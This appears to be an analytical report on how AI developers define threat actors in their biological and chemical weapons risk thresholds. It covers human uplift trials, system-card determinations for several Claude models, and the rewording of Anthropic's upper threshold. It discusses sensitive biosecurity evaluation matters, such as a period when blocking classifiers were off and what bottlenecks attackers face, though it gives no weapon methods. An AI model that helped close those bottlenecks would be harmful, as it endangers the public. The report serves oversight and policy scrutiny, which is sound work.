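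Both intervals end at 2.62, but one is for completing the core sequence and the other is for a typical single task. If a gain of 1.42 applied independently to each of three consecutive required tasks, it would multiply the chance of finishing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. There was no sign of such a large combined effect in the trial. The same statistical model put the gain for the core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

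Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its framework whether a 1.4-fold gain would meet a threshold. Even the top of the interval is below the 2.8-fold cutoff that Anthropic reportedly used in 2025, but that cutoff applied to scores for written plans. A team that scores 2.8 times as high on a plan is not necessarily 2.8 times as likely to succeed in a laboratory, and a smaller increase in actual success could matter more.

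The trial also used models from the summer of 2025. Participants with access to models could not use GPT-5 until its release on 7 August, six weeks after the trial began. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve. The result therefore provides little reassurance about the much stronger models of late 2026.

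### How well the participants match the thresholds

The table compares the participants with the threshold that each study was meant to inform or, where the study names none, the closest one.

| Study and participants | Threshold | Main mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: 50 students with a university biology course | OpenAI, High, December 2023 | More educated than the wording requires; model often refused |
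| OpenAI, 2024: 50 biologists with doctorates | OpenAI, Medium, December 2023 | Written answers only; no test of novel threats, which the higher levels cover |
| Anthropic, 2025: groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Anthropic, CBRN-3, 2025 | Two days instead of up to a year; a written plan instead of a weapon |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: 10 laboratory employees | OpenAI, High, April 2025 | No relevant training required; specialists gave help |
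| Zhang and colleagues: 57 novices | Closest to the Frontier Model Forum's "limited scientific expertise" | Some had experience of testing models; no laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices | Closest to Anthropic's lower threshold | Most had no degree; laboratory and materials supplied |

The effect of a mismatch in skill on a study's result is hard to predict. OpenAI's students may have gained more from GPT-4 than real beginners would, because they could understand its answers, or less, because they already knew some of what it told them. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that prior biology experience changed how much models helped, but they could check this only for cell culture, and a trial of 153 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

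Volunteers also lack an attacker's motive. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly rate and a completion bonus, yet 25 of their 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures. A determined attacker might keep going with or without a model, so a stronger motive could raise both groups' success rates and leave the difference between them unchanged.

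In all six rows, the studies appear to measure what individuals achieved, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold also covers groups. Groups can pool skills and repeat failed steps, so the success rates may understate what a group could achieve. OpenAI said it studied individuals because they have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify. It planned to investigate groups later. RAND used teams, but each had only three members and wrote plans instead of working in a laboratory.

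The mismatch is greatest for well-resourced teams, because none of these studies gave a model to a team with millions of dollars and several recent doctorates. Developers have instead relied on tests of the model alone. For example, *RSP Evaluations* reports that, on a biological design task, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of a group from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. This score is evidence about whether the model matches a scarce specialist's knowledge, but the test didn't measure whether a team could use the model in place of that specialist.

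A direct test would have to compare teams working alone, teams using the model and teams working with a specialist. With 20 teams of five in each group, the developer would need 300 people with suitable doctorates and 20 of the specialists whom Anthropic describes as scarce. A smaller first step would be to recruit scientists from neighbouring fields, who may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They would resemble a trained team that lacks one kind of expertise more closely than the students or the biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial did.

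## How companies have applied the definitions to their models

Developers rarely have evidence about the exact people their thresholds describe. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore added safeguards once they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic has since released models that it considers close to its threshold for novel weapons but not over it, so the wording of that threshold now matters more.

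### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's reasoning that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *How to solve AI biosecurity* instead claims that the model's result in Anthropic's uplift trial was enough to trigger the safeguards. But that result fell below the company's reported cutoff, so it can't have triggered them on its own.

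The contractors in that trial represented the actor described in the threshold, and the vague definition of that actor probably made Anthropic more cautious. To rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, the company had to show that it would not significantly help anyone who might plausibly count as having a basic technical background. A vague definition makes a developer less cautious if it acts only after finding that a model has crossed a threshold, because any doubt about who counts as the actor is a reason to wait.

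OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its evidence came mainly from tests of the model's answers and from specialists who probed the model, so OpenAI had to infer what a novice could do with it.

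In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but not enough new or complete detail to significantly help low to medium resourced actors. Google DeepMind's threshold defines the actor only by resources, but this reasoning is about the quality of the model's answers and would apply equally to a rich group and a poor one.

Anthropic's precaution also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors who supplied them could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors" (CB-1 is its label for the lower weapons threshold). The CB-1 definition would not have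 helped the vendors much, because it describes a level of training that many honest applicants also have. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Claude Mythos 5 and known weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but writes that it is difficult to be fully confident about this.

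Anthropic does not describe testing any group of people with only basic technical backgrounds. Its evidence came from automated tests and from people with much more training. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. It also scored 77% and 91% on two longer virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. These scores measure the model's knowledge and planning, but not whether a graduate could use its advice.

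Anthropic also cites information specific enough to save "even domain experts substantial time". Such information may help novices too, but in the company's chemistry tests, users with more scientific expertise got more capability out of the model. Anthropic nevertheless says it would classify a model this strong as CB-1 by default, unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The classification therefore depends very little on the definition of a novice.

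Anthropic's descriptions of participants are less consistent than its threshold. In a trial it calls a "non-expert" exercise, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others used only the internet. In another, each of five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Anthropic says in one place that these teams had a "domain expert" and in another calls them "non-expert teams". By "non-expert", it presumably means that the scientists did not specialize in the particular problem. But Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined an expert as someone with a doctorate, so the same chemists would have been experts under that definition.

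### The case for and against the upper threshold

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It said Mythos 5 was near the threshold and listed three main pieces of evidence that the model might have crossed it.

The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to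 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to support firm conclusions. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, at least two generalist teams would beat all three specialist teams 20% of the time (3 of the 15 possible top pairs). Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise only compared generalists who had the model with specialists who also had it. Anthropic's threshold is about replacing the specialist, so testing it would require comparing generalists who have the model with specialists working as they did before such models existed.

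The second piece of evidence was a prediction task about harmless viruses used in gene therapy. Mythos 5 scored highest. Unlike earlier models, it did not do worse when given potentially misleading training data, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Third, experts who probed the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

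Against this, Anthropic considered two weaknesses most disqualifying:

- The model was poor at open-ended ideas. It recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered truly new, and its designs tended to be too complicated. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed expertise to separate its promising ideas from speculation.
- It had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans that contained flaws it had itself detected, gave overly optimistic timelines, and missed how errors build up over a long project.

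Anthropic added that it could not test the model's biological designs in reality, so they may have been better or worse than they looked.

In making the decision, Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, models do less well in real work than on well-specified tests. It also considered its finding that getting the best scientific results from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts.

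The last point would be a good reason to doubt that a novice could get such results, but it matters less for the actor in this threshold, a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates. Such a team already has scientific training and could hire someone who is good with language models. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and software could fix some of the weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations. The weaknesses in ideas and judgement are harder to dismiss, because the threshold requires a team to complete the whole process and world-leading specialists are valuable partly for their judgement. In the trial with five teams, every plan had critical gaps.

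### The February and May wordings applied to Mythos 5

Anthropic published the card two weeks after rewording the upper threshold. The February version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" with exceptionally destructive weapons, while the May version covers only models that can substitute for scarce specialists. The table shows how each version applies to Anthropic's findings.

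| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Met, since any threat actor counts | Met, since Anthropic's findings concern well-resourced teams |
| Help | Apparently met | Not met, according to Anthropic, except perhaps in a few areas |
| Stages covered | Probably met | Not shown |
| Harm | Open: "far beyond" COVID-19 | Open: comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 closely matches the February threshold. It wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought that the model could probably accelerate expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This very likely counts as significant help. The main doubt is whether the harm would be severe enough, because Anthropic doesn't say whether such a team could make something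 far worse than COVID-19. If such a team could, the model seems to have crossed the February threshold.

Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable under the May wording, because a model that speeds up a team and improves its chances may still leave the team needing a specialist. But Anthropic also thinks substituting for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". The threshold doesn't specify whether a few areas are enough, although the requirement to complete the whole process suggests they are not.

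According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold.

However, Anthropic may never have applied the February wording as literally as the table does. In April, it judged that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, did not reach that version of CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the April assessment, explains that a model would need to function like a world-leading expert or a top research team to do so. This is much closer to the May wording than to "significantly help". If Anthropic's staff read the threshold the same way, the revision made the text match existing practice. Outsiders who relied on the February text would still have been misled about what the threshold required.

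Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, describes the actor differently, saying that uplift is limited for threat actors "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". That wording would leave out a team that could eventually develop them without the model but would finish years sooner with it. The February threshold had no such restriction.

### What outsiders cannot tell

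The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic changed the threshold because Mythos 5 was about to cross it. Its brief explanation of the revision doesn't mention the model. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos 5 before release but doesn't say which results it had by 26 May, or whether the people who revised the policy had seen them. It also published a conclusion only under the new wording, so outsiders can't tell what it would have concluded under the old one.

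Some evidence counts against the least charitable explanation. The May revision made the threshold stricter in one respect, by lowering the amount of harm required. Anthropic also disclosed the significant uplift in the card's summary and restricted the public version of the model anyway. Fable 5 has new classifiers that limit its use for frontier biology research and pass those requests to an older model. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access.

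Those restrictions are much like those planned under the policy for a model that does cross the threshold, so the determination made less difference to users than one might expect. It may have mattered more for security, because Anthropic recommends stronger protection once a model crosses the threshold. The company kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 and conceded that a determined, sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological abilities. It did not think states were prioritising such attempts.

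Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which explains the new restrictions, cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic thus justifies its safeguards partly by the threat from states, which it removed from the threshold in February.

A formal finding would also have sent a clearer signal to other companies and governments. Anthropic originally hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade them to act, and being "near the border" is less persuasive, even if the danger is almost the same.

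### Later models and an outside review

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, in September, had reached the lower threshold (CB-1) but not the upper one (CB-2). The actors in its policy were the same each time, but Anthropic's summaries describe them more loosely. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as meaningful help for "someone with a basic technical background" to synthesize a known weapon, which omits the policy's references to groups and to deployment. Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards.

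*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2 but finds the evidence limited. The decision rested mostly on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside organisations a version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review recommends consulting more experts and letting an outside assessor see all the unpublished data.

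The review also questions a comparison with human specialists. In a biological design task, people had two to three hours and the model had a limited computing budget. The review estimates that the human effort was worth 2 to 10 times as much as the model's budget. A larger budget might have brought the model closer to the best specialists. A well-resourced team could afford one, so the definition of the actor should determine the budget for the test as well as the choice of participants.

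### Should definitions be more exact?

Critics object that vague thresholds let developers decide for themselves whether their own products have crossed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) writes that he no longer takes such rules literally. He would expect a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it fell short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but that commitments exist for cases where a company wants an exception. He would allow companies to loosen the rules, but with a much higher bar when a decision is pending. He also worries that the May wording covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon.

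Anthropic says in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it abandoned pre-specified tests in 2024, it argued that they might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. It acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

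The history of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research supports the claim that exact definitions become outdated. Version 3.0 of the policy set a numerical test, a doubling of the rate of progress. In April the company had to clarify what should double, and in July it revised the threshold again to settle whether the threshold would apply if overall progress were steady or slowing. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the number also made these problems visible, and readers pointed out the ambiguity within weeks, which they could hardly have done with a phrase such as "significantly help".

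An exact definition can also mislead if it rests on a wrong assumption about what holds attackers back, though its precision would make the mistake easier to find. For example, a developer might define the novice as someone without laboratory experience and assume that this lack will usually stop them. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

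Anthropic's argument is mainly about tests and safeguards, and it is weaker for descriptions of actors. A company can replace its tests every few months and still keep the same description of a team. Descriptions of actors do go out of date too, as Anthropic's three versions of the upper threshold suggest. When a company changes a description, it could apply both the old and the new wording to its next model and publish both results. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 without revealing anything about how a weapon works.

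Anthropic's policy allows it to redact information for public safety. Public safety is a stronger reason to withhold the exact steps at which attackers get stuck, which could help them, than to withhold an actor's degree, budget and number of colleagues. Publishing the size and working time of Anthropic's well-resourced team, for instance, would do little to help anyone build a weapon.

### Proposals for common definitions

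The present definitions make it almost impossible to compare companies. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High in biology and was preparing for Critical, and Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but these ratings don't show which model is closer to helping with a novel weapon. OpenAI asks whether a model enables an expert, while Anthropic asks whether it replaces one. If Mythos 5 makes an expert team faster and more likely to succeed, it is unclear whether it "enables" an expert in OpenAI's sense.

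The Frontier Model Forum's shared "non-expert" threshold was an attempt at common wording, but it covers only the least skilled actors. For the rest, companies could agree on a few profiles like RAND's classes of attacker and report what each could do with a new model. The profiles could be, for instance, a graduate working alone, a small group of graduates, a funded team with doctorates, and a state program. Using several profiles would address the objection that a single shared definition would lead every company to miss the same risks. It would also require much more testing, and companies would probably have to rely on expert judgement to assess what a state program could do.

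*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* starts from the Mythos 5 case, in which Anthropic introduced protective measures against novel weapons even though the model had not crossed the threshold, so many real decisions now fall in a grey area. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in weapons development. A model that replaced specialists in a few areas could then reach a defined level instead of being described as "near the border".

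Adding levels creates more boundaries to argue about, as critics found when Google DeepMind separated "significant" from "severe" harm. Levels based on bottlenecks might be easier to test, because testers could check one kind of expertise at a time. But publishing them in full might reveal where attackers most need help. An outside body could hold the detailed version and confirm whether a model had reached each level.

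Anthropic itself says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Outside judges would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still need to decide who counts as a well-resourced team. That is harder in biology than in cybersecurity, because an outside body can ask for a working attack on a test computer but can't safely ask for a working biological weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that the dangerous level was better defined for cyber attacks and that biological capability is harder to observe and measure.
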